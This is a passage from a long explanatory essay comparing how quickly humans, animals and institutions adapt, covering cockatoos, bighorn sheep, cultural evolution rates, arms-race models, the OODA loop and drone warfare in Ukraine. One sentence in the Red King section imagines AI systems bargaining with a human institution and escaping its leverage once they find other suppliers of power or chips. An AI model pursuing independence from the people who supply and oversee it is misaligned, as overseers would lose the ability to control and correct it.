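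*Temporal dynamics and policy implications in an innovation arms race* (Chimento, Dalmaijer and colleagues, 2025) later tested cockatoos in one area and found that several could defeat even strong protections such as locks. But residents there were protecting fewer bins than in 2019 and tended to avoid the most costly methods. People who could easily have invented a better lock may have decided that a little spilled rubbish was not worth the trouble, so the contest is a poor measure of how fast humans can respond when much is at stake.

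In simulations, social learning made both households and cockatoos adapt faster. Some policies to protect bins backfired because they sped up the cockatoos' learning or pushed the problem into neighbouring areas.

### How long it takes to relearn a migration

Animals can copy a behaviour quickly, but developing it from scratch can take decades, as bighorn sheep and moose show. Many herds migrate each year to follow fresh plant growth, which is most nutritious at different times in different places. Hunting and disease wiped out many bighorn herds in the American West in the late nineteenth century. Wildlife managers later moved sheep from surviving migratory herds into the empty areas, which the sheep knew nothing about.

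Jesmer, Merkle and colleagues (2018), in *Is ungulate migration culturally transmitted?*, tracked sheep with GPS collars. In four herds that had lived in the same place for more than 200 years, 65–100% of the sheep migrated, compared with only seven of 80 relocated sheep. Since the relocated sheep came from migratory herds, genes can't easily explain the difference. The landscape alone doesn't explain it either, because migration was no more common where the wave of plant growth across the land was longer or stronger.

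All seven relocated animals that migrated had joined herds that managers re-established about 30 years earlier. In their 2025 article, Jesmer, Fugate and Kauffman add that animals placed in such knowledgeable herds began migrating within one or two years.

The researchers also measured how well each animal timed its movements to the best plant growth by comparing it with two imaginary animals, one that wandered at random and one that knew exactly when the plants would peak everywhere. By this measure, sheep from the old herds knew about twice as much as the relocated ones. They then added more sheep herds and five moose populations, which had lived in their areas for roughly 10 to 110 years. The longer a population had been there, the better its members tracked the plants and the more of them migrated.

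Goldman (2018) reports in *Sheep Teach Each Other How to Migrate Long Distances* that a relocated sheep herd may need 50 or 60 years before half its members are good at tracking plants. Moose may need a century or longer, possibly because they are more solitary and have fewer chances to copy each other. At about seven years per generation, that is around eight generations for the sheep and at least fourteen for the moose.

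A sheep that can follow experienced companions therefore learns in a year or two what a herd without them takes half a century to develop. Most of the adaptation cycle is spent producing a good response, and spreading it takes comparatively little time. So the sperm whales' 2.4 years should not be taken as the usual speed of animal social learning, since the whales may have needed only to drop a habit. The evidence on migration is still limited. Jesmer, Fugate and Kauffman think culture is the most likely explanation but call it a hypothesis that needs more testing.

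### Building on what others have learned

The sheep and moose seem to add to their knowledge over generations, which Jesmer, Merkle and colleagues describe as cumulative culture. But all of this knowledge is about where and when to find good food. The sperm whales show even less sign of building one defence on another. Whalers' success fell for a few years and then levelled off, but it should have kept falling if the whales had kept improving. The whales and whalers may also have kept improving at the same rate, which would look the same in the logbooks.

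Human hunters could combine steam engines, guns and explosives that other people had developed, often for other purposes. No one has found anything comparable among the whales, sheep or cockatoos. Some cockatoos get past several kinds of bin protection, but it is unclear whether other birds learn these skills from them, let alone improve them.

Useful inventions can also stay local. Cockatoos in western Sydney have learned to drink from public fountains by twisting the handle. *Emergence of a novel drinking innovation in an urban population* (2025) describes one fountain where 46% of the marked birds managed to drink, a much larger share than at Stanwell Park, where nine birds opened bins. The habit has lasted at least two years. Public fountains are common elsewhere, but the researchers know of no other place where cockatoos use them this way.

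Sperm whales face a similar social barrier. Family units associate only with units from their own clan, a large group with shared patterns of clicks. Whales from two clans can live less than 50 km apart without mixing, so a defence that spreads through one clan may never reach the other. But a clan can include thousands of whales across thousands of kilometres, so a defence could still spread widely within one.

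### Lost knowledge and stubborn traditions

Animals have no written records, so what they have learned lasts only as long as a living animal remembers it or a physical trace, such as a trail, survives. Deaths can therefore harm a population beyond reducing its size. Eguiguren and colleagues describe a hypothesis that whalers removed so many sperm whales from the eastern tropical Pacific that the survivors lost valuable knowledge about their surroundings. This might help explain why the whales there reproduced slowly for 15 years after the whaling moratorium. Older females may be especially important because they can help their social units survive even when they have few or no more calves. The hypothesis is hard to test because heavy whaling could have lowered birth rates in other ways.

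Migrating herds can lose knowledge without a mass death. If a fence or a road blocks their route for long enough, the animals that knew the route die and the young never learn it. Removing the barrier reopens the land, but the herd may need decades to learn to use it well again.

Social learning can also keep animals attached to behaviour that no longer works. The southern resident killer whales of the North Pacific have learned from each other to prefer Chinook salmon. Chinook have become scarcer and the whales have declined, although they could eat other prey. More time would help them only if some whales broke with the tradition and others followed. Loyalty to old migration routes may be one reason some baleen whales have recovered from hunting in some places but not in others, according to *A deepening understanding of animal culture suggests lessons for conservation* (2021).

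Animals often do well to follow the majority, because trying an unknown food can be dangerous. Sydney's cockatoos do this to some extent when they learn about new food, and *Wild parrots exhibit age-dependent conformity when learning about novel food* (2026) finds that the tendency depends on their age. But following the majority can make a population adapt more slowly when its surroundings change and the majority is wrong.

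Animals can also copy behaviour that brings them into new conflicts with humans. Male sperm whales off Alaska have learned from each other to take fish from fishing lines, which has increased conflict with fishers. Off southern Chile, where sperm whales also take fish from lines, some whales have become entangled and a fisherman has shot at one.

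## How culture, technology and institutions speed up human adaptation

Humans copy each other, as cockatoos and bighorn sheep do. But humans also deliberately improve what they copy, and they can preserve it in tools, books and training after the inventor has died. Researchers' estimates of how much this speeds up human adaptation range from hardly at all to about 300 times, depending on what they measured and over what period.

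### Why culture can change faster than genes

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson treat culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes. Culture can change faster partly because people work on a technique before they pass it on. For example, a toolmaker whose spear points keep snapping can try thicker ones and teach apprentices only the version that held. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, calls this "guided variation" and contrasts it with biological evolution, in which mutations arise whether or not they would be useful.

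Unlike genetic selection, cultural selection also doesn't depend on some people dying or having fewer children. A village can reject dozens of trap designs in one season without anyone dying as a result.

Culture can also spread between people of the same age, as a disease does. Suppose one person in 1,000 knows a better way to store food. If only their children could inherit the method, and families who had it raised 10% more surviving children than others, it would take about 73 generations to reach half the population, or about 1,450 years at 20 years per generation. If instead everyone who knew the method taught it to one new person a year, half the population would know it in nine years.

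Finally, the gains can outlast the people who made them. An apprentice starts with the master's best design, and a reader can learn from someone who died centuries ago. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* argues that this makes genius less important than one might think, because moderately intelligent people who keep inventing and selecting over generations can fairly quickly produce things that no single genius could invent. Even paper clips and dinner forks developed through a series of worse versions.

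People can benefit from a technique without understanding it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. Long leaching and toasting make it edible. A shorter process can leave small amounts of cyanide that nobody can taste but that cause serious harm over the years. A cook who skipped a step would save hours and notice nothing wrong, so people are safer if they follow the tradition even when a step seems unnecessary to them.

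### Measuring the pace in darwins

To compare the pace of culture with that of biology, researchers need a unit that works for both arrowheads and beaks. Perreault used the *darwin*, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1949:

rate in darwins = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| ÷ time in millions of years

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average size of something at the start and the end, and ln is the natural logarithm. One darwin is a change by a factor of e, about 2.72, in a million years. If the average length of arrowheads grew from 30 to 33 mm over a century, the rate would be 0.0953 ÷ 0.0001, or 953 darwins. The unit depends only on the ratio of the two sizes, so it can be used to compare rates of change in things as different in size as houses and beaks.

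Perreault collected 573 rates of change in technologies and compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. The technology rates came mostly from North American archaeology and included changes in the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the diameter of pipe stems. Technologies changed at 4,709 darwins on average and animals at 3,187.

These averages are not much use, because measured rates fall as the interval between measurements grows. Suppose the average beak in a bird population grows by 2% one year and shrinks back the next. The measured rate is nearly 20,000 darwins over the first year and zero over both years. Longer intervals contain more of these reversals. Many traits also stop changing once they reach a size that works, so measuring them over a longer interval gives a lower average rate. Recent technology seems to change so much faster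 than ancient technology partly because archaeologists tend to measure recent change over shorter intervals.

Perreault therefore estimated the typical rate for each group at the same interval.

| Interval | Animals, darwins | Technologies, darwins | Typical change in animals | Typical change in technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 month | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 year | 14,707 | 21,989 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
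| 1,000 years | 60.9 | 348.5 | 6% | 42% |

Technologies change only about one and a half times as fast as animals over a year, but nearly six times as fast over a millennium. The difference grows because cultural change accumulates better. When the interval goes from one year to a thousand, total change roughly quadruples in animals but grows almost 20-fold in technologies. Perreault suggests that plasticity may account for some of the animals' quick changes over short intervals, in which case the one-year comparison overstates how fast they evolve.

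Even a sixfold lead is smaller than most people would guess, and it may be an underestimate. Measuring a tool's length or width misses a switch to a different tool. When hunters replace bows with rifles, they stop making arrowheads, so measurements of arrowhead length don't record the change. Perreault also thinks archaeologists miss some of the fastest changes because a sudden break in style looks the same as new people moving in.

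However, Perreault left out animal populations that humans had disturbed. Harvested populations change about four times as fast as those under natural pressures, so over a year or so some of them may well change as fast as a typical technology. The darwin also measures any change in size, whether or not it is useful, so a fashion for thinner pipe stems scores as highly as a better arrowhead.

Many of the animals with the fastest measured rates have very short generations, so Perreault also calculated the change per generation, using 20 years for humans and excluding fossils, whose generation times are uncertain. Measured per generation, technologies changed faster than animals over every interval. Culture therefore lets humans change on the timescale of short-lived animals while keeping their long childhoods and large brains.

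### Pop songs, novels and cars

In 2020, a group led by Armand Leroi, an evolutionary biologist at Imperial College London, found that modern songs, novels, medical articles and cars had changed about as fast as most of the animal populations in its comparison. According to Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), the group measured changes in the musical content of American hit songs, the topics of nineteenth-century novels and British Medical Journal articles, and the body size of cars sold in the United States. The data included 17,094 songs and 2,210 car models, Scientific American reports. The group compared these rates of change with those of about a dozen animal populations, including Darwin's finches and the peppered moths of northern England.

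Songs vary a lot from year to year, but they keep returning to an average that changes slowly. Medical treatments have improved a lot in 50 years, yet medical journals still cover many of the same general topics. Leroi suspects that people like moderate novelty and that anything too different therefore fails to catch on.

Perreault objected to the choice of animals because most of them have generations of about a year. In Perreault's view, the interesting comparison is with a species that lives as long as humans do. If culture changes as fast as moths and snails evolve, it changes far faster than human bodies could.

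Leroi agreed that even the slowest cultural objects evolve faster than human biology, but defended the comparison. If a song's offspring are the later songs it inspires, then a song also has a generation time of about a year, roughly the time it takes to write, produce and release new music. Leroi also told Inside Science that the group had no suitable data on computers or mobile phones, but that computers almost certainly evolve very fast compared with living things.

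Both comparisons are sound, but they answer different questions. Perreault's measures how much culture speeds up change in a slow-breeding species. In a conflict between two species, however, how much each can change in a year matters more. By that measure, short-lived animals such as the insects a farmer fights are serious competition, even if their speed comes from having short generations. Gorillas are a simpler case because their generations are about as long as human ones.

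Neither study measured how fast people respond to a threat. People weren't changing the topics of novels to solve an urgent problem, and the slow change in pop music is weak evidence of what people can do when their lives depend on it.

### How culture let humans spread

In *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, Perreault (2026) asked how long an ordinary group of mammals would need to occupy as much of the world as humans do. Humans live across about 132 million square kilometres. According to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*, this is as much land as all other mammals occupy combined. Grey wolves, the next most widespread mammal, cover half as much as humans.

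The study used range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal, combined into genera, families and orders. As ASU News' *How humans took over the planet* explains, Perreault then worked out how the size of a group's range relates to its age, its number of species and the variety of its body sizes. Larger ranges tend to go with more evolution by these measures. Extending the relationships to a range as large as the human one gave about 88 million years and 2,200 species. *Homo sapiens* did it as a single species in about 300,000 years, so

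88,000,000 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 293.

This is where the figure of 300 times comes from. Humans managed it with less genetic variety than a single population of wild chimpanzees has.

Humans as a whole have many more responses available than any one community does. No single group can live everywhere. Hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari and Inuit from Greenland might struggle to survive in each other's environments. Each group specialises in its own surroundings, as separate animal species do, but people can still learn from or marry into other groups.

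The study can't show that culture alone made the difference. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, told Scientific American that the cause could be cooperation, language, individual intellect or some mixture of them. Some of this disagreement may be about definitions. In a passage quoted in the World Socialist Web Site's *How humans’ capacity for cultural adaptation allowed them to spread* (2026), Perreault counts "social norms that sustain large-scale cooperation" as cultural adaptations. Mammals also face limits other than slow adaptation. Many can't cross the sea, while people can cross it by boat without first adapting to a new climate.

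More importantly for the gorilla comparison, spreading into habitats is different from beating an opponent. People who learn to live in a desert can keep using the same wells and clothing because the desert doesn't adapt to them, whereas hunted animals and rival armies do. The 300 is a ratio between the times needed to occupy the world, so it shouldn't be read as humans' adaptation speed relative to any particular animal.

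### Why the pace of culture varies

Acheulean handaxes, stone tools made by human ancestors, stayed broadly similar for more than a million years. *The Acheulean handaxe* points out that technology changed much faster after these handaxes disappeared, 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. This difference in pace is hard to explain if people learned to make both the handaxes and the later tools purely from each other.

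One proposed explanation is that brains improved, but a lasting improvement doesn't easily account for a gap in the African evidence. Signs of modern behaviour appear at several sites there by 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, vanish between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and return later. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* finds a major problem with a similar proposal, that a lucky mutation made *Homo sapiens* more creative around 50,000 years ago. Neanderthals seem to have sped up at about the same time. The climate was unusually unstable then, which may have favoured people who relied on culture, and as their numbers grew they would have come up with more ideas.

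This is a version of the *population size hypothesis*, which *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* describes as a feedback loop. Larger populations keep and accumulate more culture, and better technology supports more people. A population can settle into one of two stable states, either small with little technology or large with a lot. A group in the small state might stay there for a very long time, however clever its members are.

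Contact between groups may also speed up adaptation. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models several populations that invent things separately and occasionally exchange migrants. The migrants bring techniques that people can combine with local ones to create new techniques. Some of these combinations let the land support more people, who then invent more. In this model, a small change in population size can have a disproportionately large effect on the number of techniques.

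### How groups lose techniques

Henrich published a model in 2004 of how the same process can run backwards. Everyone in a population tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few happen to be better, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. The average change in skill per generation is

change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of people who learn from each other, α measures how much skill a typical copy loses, and β measures how much copies vary. A larger population makes more attempts to copy a skill, so its best attempt is likely to be better.

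For a skill with the invented values α = 8 and β = 1, the break-even population is about 1,670 learners. With 4,000 learners the skill improves each generation, and with 800 it gets worse. If the skill is slightly harder to copy, with α = 9, the break-even population rises to about 4,550. A shrinking population should therefore first lose the techniques that are hardest to copy and keep the easy ones.

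Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. The few thousand people living there when Europeans arrived had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland. Older archaeological layers contain bone tools and fish remains, but both had disappeared by about 3,000 years ago. Henrich concluded that the Tasmanians had too few people to maintain the more difficult skills.

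Critics, including the anthropologist Dwight Read, replied that the Tasmanians may have had less use for those tools. People who can live well on seals and wallabies don't necessarily need to fish. The archaeological remains alone can't easily settle this, because a skill disappears from the record in the same way whether people forgot it or chose to stop using it.

Comparisons between societies give mixed results too. Michelle Kline and Boyd reported in 2010 that larger island populations in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones, but they compared only ten societies. Mark Collard and colleagues found that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depended more on the risk of running out of food than on population size. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity, and questioned whether people copy the most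 skilled member of their group, as Henrich's model assumes.

The Inuit of far north-western Greenland are a clearer case of loss. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, fishing spears and bows. The survivors went without them for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again. They evidently still had a use for kayaks, since they took them up again as soon as someone showed them how. But the epidemic killed the experts within a short time, so the case doesn't confirm Henrich's model of gradual decline. The Inuit relearned the skills from people who had them, much like the bighorn sheep that learned to migrate within a year or two once they had experienced companions.

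### How institutions speed up adaptation

An *institution* is a lasting set of rules or roles, such as a court, a university or a hunting licence. Institutions can shorten several steps of the adaptation cycle, and research institutions do most for the step of producing responses. Suppose that anyone who works full-time on a problem has a 1% chance of solving it in a given year. One person would need a century on average. If a hundred people try independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds within the year is

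1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real researchers gain less than this from working in larger numbers, because they read the same papers and try the same things, although they also learn from each other's failures. A society also has to feed them while they fail, which is easier if other people specialise in growing food. More researchers won't necessarily make a test run faster either, and the same would have been true for the residents with the fox problem.

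Institutions also help when a response works only if everyone adopts it together. Swedes used to drive on the left, and no driver could safely switch alone. On 3 September 1967, traffic across the country stopped just before five in the morning, moved to the right-hand side and set off again at five. The switch took minutes, but the argument and preparation before it took years. About 83% of voters had rejected the change in a 1955 referendum, and parliament approved it only in 1963.

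Many human responses to animals work by changing a rule, which changes what many people do without having to persuade each one separately. Wildlife managers did this when they changed the legal horn size for bighorn rams, as did governments when they agreed to stop commercial whaling.

### How institutions slow it down

The rules and habits that make people act together also make it harder for anyone to act differently. Perreault notes that people who break a group's norms may face punishment, and that many follow the majority or keep to old ways as a mark of who they are. Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. Keeping to tradition works well if the swords are good, and it also protects people who eat bitter manioc, but it becomes a problem when conditions change and the old method stops working.

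Laws and customs also tend to trail behind new technology, a delay that the sociologist William Ogburn named *cultural lag* in 1922. One of his examples was the American factory, where machines were injuring large numbers of workers by the late nineteenth century, but the law made it hard for them to win compensation from their employers. Most states passed workers' compensation laws only after 1910, when the threat was already decades old. Any measure of human response time that stopped at the invention of a technical fix would therefore leave out much of the delay.

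Institutions can change faster than technology. In *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates*, Currie and Mace (2014) found that social customs generally changed more than customs tied to the physical environment. They studied 112 Bantu-speaking societies in Africa and 100 Austronesian-speaking societies in south-east Asia and the Pacific, using the family trees of the languages to infer how often each of 28 customs must have changed as the societies split from one another. Roofing materials had changed about five times in the Bantu-speaking societies and twice in the Austronesian-speaking ones, while the organisation of households had changed at least 39 and 49 times.

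Currie and Mace suggest that people can easily tell when a roof leaks, so they stick with materials that work. The effects of an inheritance rule are harder to judge, and a rule that suits an eldest son may not suit anyone else in the family. Social rules can therefore change often without improving, so a high rate of institutional change is poor evidence of a short response time. Ogburn's lag may have a similar cause, since people who can't agree on whether a law is failing will probably be slow to replace it.

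Fast change can also make a problem harder to notice. *Evolution and sustainability* warns that when the world changes quickly, people struggle to pass on an accurate idea of what it used to be like. Each generation may then take the conditions it grew up with as normal, which ecologists call a *shifting baseline*. A fishing village could lose most of its fish over a century without noticing the full decline, because each generation compares its catch only with the already reduced catches of its childhood.

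## What happens when a fast adapter faces a slow one

When two sides adapt to each other, each new measure gives the opponent a new problem. Sydney residents put bricks on their bins to keep cockatoos out, the cockatoos learned to push off the lighter bricks, and some residents turned to locks. A simple model of these exchanges suggests that adapting faster than an opponent helps a lot at first, but that further speed soon adds little. The number of countermeasures each side could find may matter more than its speed.

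### A turn-taking model

The model is an illustration with invented numbers. Two sides, A and B, take turns answering each other's latest measure. A side is ahead from the moment its measure comes into general use until the opponent has a working answer. If A's response time is t_A and B's is t_B, a full round lasts t_A + t_B, and A is ahead for t_B of it:

A's share of the time ahead = t_B ÷ (t_A + t_B)

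If hunters need one year to adapt to a change in their prey's behaviour, and the prey need ten years to adapt to a change in hunting methods, the hunters are ahead for ten of every eleven years.

| A's relative adaptation speed (t_B ÷ t_A) | Time A is ahead | Time B is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A gains 41 percentage points by going from equal speed to a tenfold advantage, but only eight more by going from tenfold to a hundredfold. The extra speed could still be valuable if being behind for long would seriously harm A. Hunters with a hundredfold advantage over the same prey would be behind for about five weeks at a time instead of a year.

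A more detailed biological model leads to the same formula. In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) studied a game between two populations with two variants each. One population, such as a parasite, does well when the variants match, and the other, such as its host, does well when they differ, so both have to keep switching. If mutations are rare and selection is strong, the faster population is ahead for the share of time given in the table, with speed measured by how often new mutants arise.

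Weaker selection reduces the advantage because useful variants often die out by chance. For two populations of 50 in which the better variant raises reproduction by 5%, Veller and colleagues' formula gives the population that produces mutants ten times as often an 84% chance of being ahead, compared with 91% under strong selection.

### When one side runs out of answers

So far, both sides always find an answer eventually. Suppose instead that B finds one with probability p each time, and that A stays ahead for good once B fails. On average, B finds p ÷ (1 − p) answers before it fails.

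| B's chance of finding an answer each time | Average number of answers before B fails | Chance that B answers ten measures in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 90% |

After each answer, B stays ahead until A responds, which takes one year in the hunting example. Prey with p = 0.5 would therefore spend an average of one year ahead over the whole contest, and prey with p = 0.9 would spend nine. Halving the prey's response time would make those years come sooner but would not add to them.

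Speed doesn't make up for a narrow range of responses either. Suppose A responds a hundred times as fast as B but has only a 50% chance of finding each answer, while B always finds one. On average, A will find one answer before it fails to find the next and B takes the lead for good.

Nineteenth-century sperm whales seem to have found an answer to rowing boats but none to steam-powered ships with harpoon guns. One such case isn't enough to estimate p, especially since p can change during a contest. It may fall as a side uses up the easy answers, or rise if people can combine old inventions into new ones.

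The model also assumes that the slow side survives while it is behind. A population pushed beyond its critical rate of change may die out before it evolves a response it was capable of evolving. In that case, faster adaptation would have saved it.

### When speed decides little

If the first attack leaves one side unable to respond, it doesn't matter how fast either side can adapt. When hunters kill every member of a species in one season, none survive to adapt. The outcome depends on what each side can do on the day the conflict starts, although one side may have gained its advantage by adapting faster beforehand. Nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines largely so that they can still retaliate after a surprise attack.

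Slow feedback makes the two sides more equal. Suppose A needs one day to devise a measure and B needs 100, but both must then wait a year to learn whether it works. Their response times are 366 and 465 days, so A is ahead only 56% of the time, compared with 99% without the wait. People who try a new way of preparing bitter manioc face this kind of delay, since the harm from leftover cyanide can take years to appear.

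Limits on physical production can also cancel an advantage in speed. An engineer who designs ten new devices a month is little better off than one who designs two if each has a factory that can make only one of those designs. The side with more factories may win even if it invents more slowly. Production matters less in contests over software flaws and fixes, because copying software costs almost nothing.

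### Arms races in nature

Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, describe how predators and prey can drive each other's evolution. An adaptation in the predators changes which prey survive, the prey evolve a counter-adaptation, and that changes which predators do well. Dawkins and Krebs suggest that the side with more at stake may evolve faster, and call this the *life-dinner principle*. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal, so selection for running speed should be stronger on rabbits.

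*Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024) puts this idea into equations and finds that other factors easily override it. In the model, selection is stronger on the prey only if the share of prey deaths caused by predators is larger than the share of predator deaths caused by hunger. If foxes caused 10% of rabbit deaths and hunger caused 30% of fox deaths, selection would be stronger on the foxes. A single chase still matters more to the rabbit, but rabbits usually far outnumber foxes, so each rabbit is in few chases. Biologists call this the *rare-enemy principle*.

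McLean and colleagues also modelled how the running speeds of both species evolve. The species with shorter generations did not always end up ahead. This is compatible with Veller and colleagues' finding that faster evolution always helps in a purely hostile contest. Evolving faster improves a population's position, but an opponent with other advantages may still stay ahead.

The life-dinner principle would favour gorillas over poachers, since a gorilla that fails to escape a poacher dies, while a poacher who fails loses a day's income. Whatever put humans ahead outweighed this difference in stakes.

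The best-known theory of such contests is the *Red Queen hypothesis*, which the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973. It is named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Van Valen argued that species must keep evolving because their enemies do, and that on average they get no better at surviving. He was trying to explain why old groups of species seem as likely to go extinct as young ones. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, note that the fossil evidence for this pattern is disputed, but find good evidence that living species drive each other's evolution.

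Arms races can also stop escalating. Dawkins and Krebs point out that one side may wipe out the other, or the two may cycle without end. Brockhurst and colleagues describe an experiment with a bacterium and a virus that infects it. At first, the bacteria became more resistant and the viruses more infectious. But resistance reduced the bacteria's fitness in other ways, and as these losses built up, the bacteria could no longer respond by becoming more resistant. From then on, both populations switched between variants suited to particular opponents, without becoming more resistant or infectious overall.

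A side with few answers can therefore last much longer than the estimate p ÷ (1 − p) if its old answers work again after the opponent changes its approach. A gorilla population could benefit in this way if poachers gave up a method that the animals had learned to avoid, as long as the gorillas had kept the habit.

### When the slower side gains more

Evolving quickly can be a disadvantage when two species cooperate. *The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) models how species that help each other come to divide the benefits. Some ants, for example, protect caterpillars from parasites, and the caterpillars feed the ants a sugary secretion. Each species would gain by giving less and receiving more, but both lose if the arrangement breaks down.

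In a simple version of the game, every individual is either selfish or generous. A selfish individual with a generous partner scores 2, and the partner scores 1. Two selfish individuals score nothing. Two generous ones each score k, which can be set to 1.5. Over time, one species becomes entirely selfish and the other entirely generous.

If most individuals in both species start out selfish, an individual does better by being generous, because it gets 1 instead of 0. The faster species becomes generous first. The slower species then does better by staying selfish, so it gets the larger share. If most individuals start out generous, an individual does better by being selfish, because it gets 2 instead of 1.5. The faster species becomes selfish first and gets the larger share.

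With k = 1.5, generosity is the better strategy when more than a third of potential partners are selfish, so the first situation is more common. If one species evolves far faster than the other and all starting mixes are equally likely, the slower one gets the larger share in two-thirds of cases. But if two generous individuals score only 0.5 each, the slower species gets the larger share in only 40% of cases.

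Geography can help the slower species. Selfish individuals with generous partners leave the most offspring, so most individuals probably come from areas where their own species is selfish. When such individuals from the two species meet, both are selfish, and the faster species tends to give way. In the Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003), Lachmann compares this with the finding in economics that having "one's hands tied" sometimes helps a bargainer. For example, ants that are slow to accept less food from caterpillars put pressure on them to provide more.

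The advantage can pass from one species to the other. Veller and colleagues found that over thousands of generations, rare mutations can switch a pair of species from one arrangement to the other. Differences in generation time or mutation rate then have almost no effect on which species does better in the long run. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) found that rewards for cooperation, or unequal numbers of partners, can also shift the advantage. Bergstrom told the University of Washington that natural selection probably does not favour slow evolution as such.

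The slower side gains only while the faster one still needs it. A slow-changing human institution might win concessions from AI systems that depended on it for electricity or computer chips, but it would lose that leverage once they had another supplier.

### Deciding faster than an opponent

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, developed a theory of conflict in which tempo is central. In his briefings, collected in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), each side repeats a cycle of observation, orientation (making sense of what it has observed), decision and action, known as the *OODA loop*. Boyd's ideas came from air combat and later influenced the US Marine Corps and the Army.

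In the turn-taking model, A waits for B's answer before changing again, but Boyd in effect advises A not to wait. Suppose B needs ten days to respond and A changes tactics every three. By the time B's response is ready, A has changed tactics three times and no longer does what B prepared for. Unless the response also works against the new tactics, B may never be ahead. A needs enough good tactics to keep this up.

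Boyd also expected fast changes to confuse the opponent. In briefing charts on the website Slightly East of New (2010), Boyd argues that the slower side cannot form a mental picture that fits the changing threat, which leads to "confusion and disorder". The slower side would then make worse decisions and make them later.

However, speed can do harm when decisions rest on bad information. Suppose one commander decides every day and is right half the time, while another decides every two days and is right 90% of the time. Over 20 days, the quick commander makes ten good decisions and ten bad ones, while the slower one makes nine good and one bad. The quick commander does better only if mistakes do almost no harm.

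A quick reaction can also be what an opponent wants. A commander who rushes reserves towards a fake attack leaves the real target open, and might have noticed the trick by waiting for a second report. Boyd's followers accept this. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* warns that a focus on absolute speed "can lead one astray" and uses deception as its example. INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, says that concluding the shorter loop always wins oversimplifies Boyd's work.

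### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a well-documented contest between two fast adapters. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) traces how drones and the defences against them developed from 2022 to 2025.

| Period | Drones | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ukraine uses commercial drones to spot Russian columns 8–10 km away, then adds amplifiers and remote antennas | Russia jams radio signals from trucks |
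| 2023 | Pilots fly small explosive drones into targets using a live video feed | Jammers shrink to devices of 1–30 kg |
| 2024 | Fibre-optic cables replace the radio link on some drones | Jamming no longer works against these drones, so soldiers must physically stop them |
| 2025 | Software helps drones find and follow targets | Defenders rely more on barriers, guns and interceptor drones |

Radio-controlled drones kept changing too. Molloy reports in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* that most used two main frequency bands in 2023, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, their frequencies ranged from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and the front had too few jammers to cover them all. One participant in Molloy's research said the contest changed weekly. Major modifications to long-range drones took four to six weeks.

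Fibre-optic drones show that copying an idea can take much less time than bringing it into general use. A Ukrainian radio expert first documented Russian ones on 7 March 2024, and Ukrainians had copied them a week later. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that it had already built its first fibre-optic drone in 2022, but 500 metres of cable then cost $1,000. At that price, the cable for a 20 km flight would have cost $40,000.

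Ukraine struggled to make these drones in large numbers, while Russia expanded production from November 2024. In spring 2025, a Russian unit used them against Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region and damaged or destroyed hundreds of vehicles within a few weeks, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*. Ukraine had the idea early and could copy a working example within a week, but it fell behind because Russia scaled up production first. The time needed to train people also limited Ukraine. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, the biggest lesson Ukraine has drawn from the war is to train people early, because the training cannot be shortened.

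Soldiers defended against fibre-optic drones partly with old methods, shooting them down with shotguns and putting up nets. The cable makes a drone heavier and slower and can snag on trees, so the drones had to slow down in the wooded parts of Kursk, where they were easier to hit. Defenders could therefore rely on responses they already had that still worked, without needing an invention as advanced as the drone.

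The record is less complete for Russia than for Ukraine, because both studies draw heavily on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. Neither country appears to have stayed far ahead for long, as the model predicts for opponents with similar response times. But drones in general gained on the defences against them. The share of battlefield casualties caused by drones rose from under 10% in 2022 to over 70% in 2025, according to Kostiuk and colleagues, while the two sides' production grew from thousands of drones a year to millions. Soldiers on both sides faced a greater threat from drones than at the start, even though both armies had been adapting to them almost continuously.

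## Whether adaptation speed explains human dominance over animals

Humans and animals are far from evenly matched, unlike the two armies in Ukraine. According to the speed hypothesis, this is because animals take much longer to respond. But humans also reason better than other animals, inherit more knowledge and cooperate with far more strangers, and any of these differences could be the cause. On the evidence so far, speed explains how humans built up their lead better than it explains why animals never countered it.

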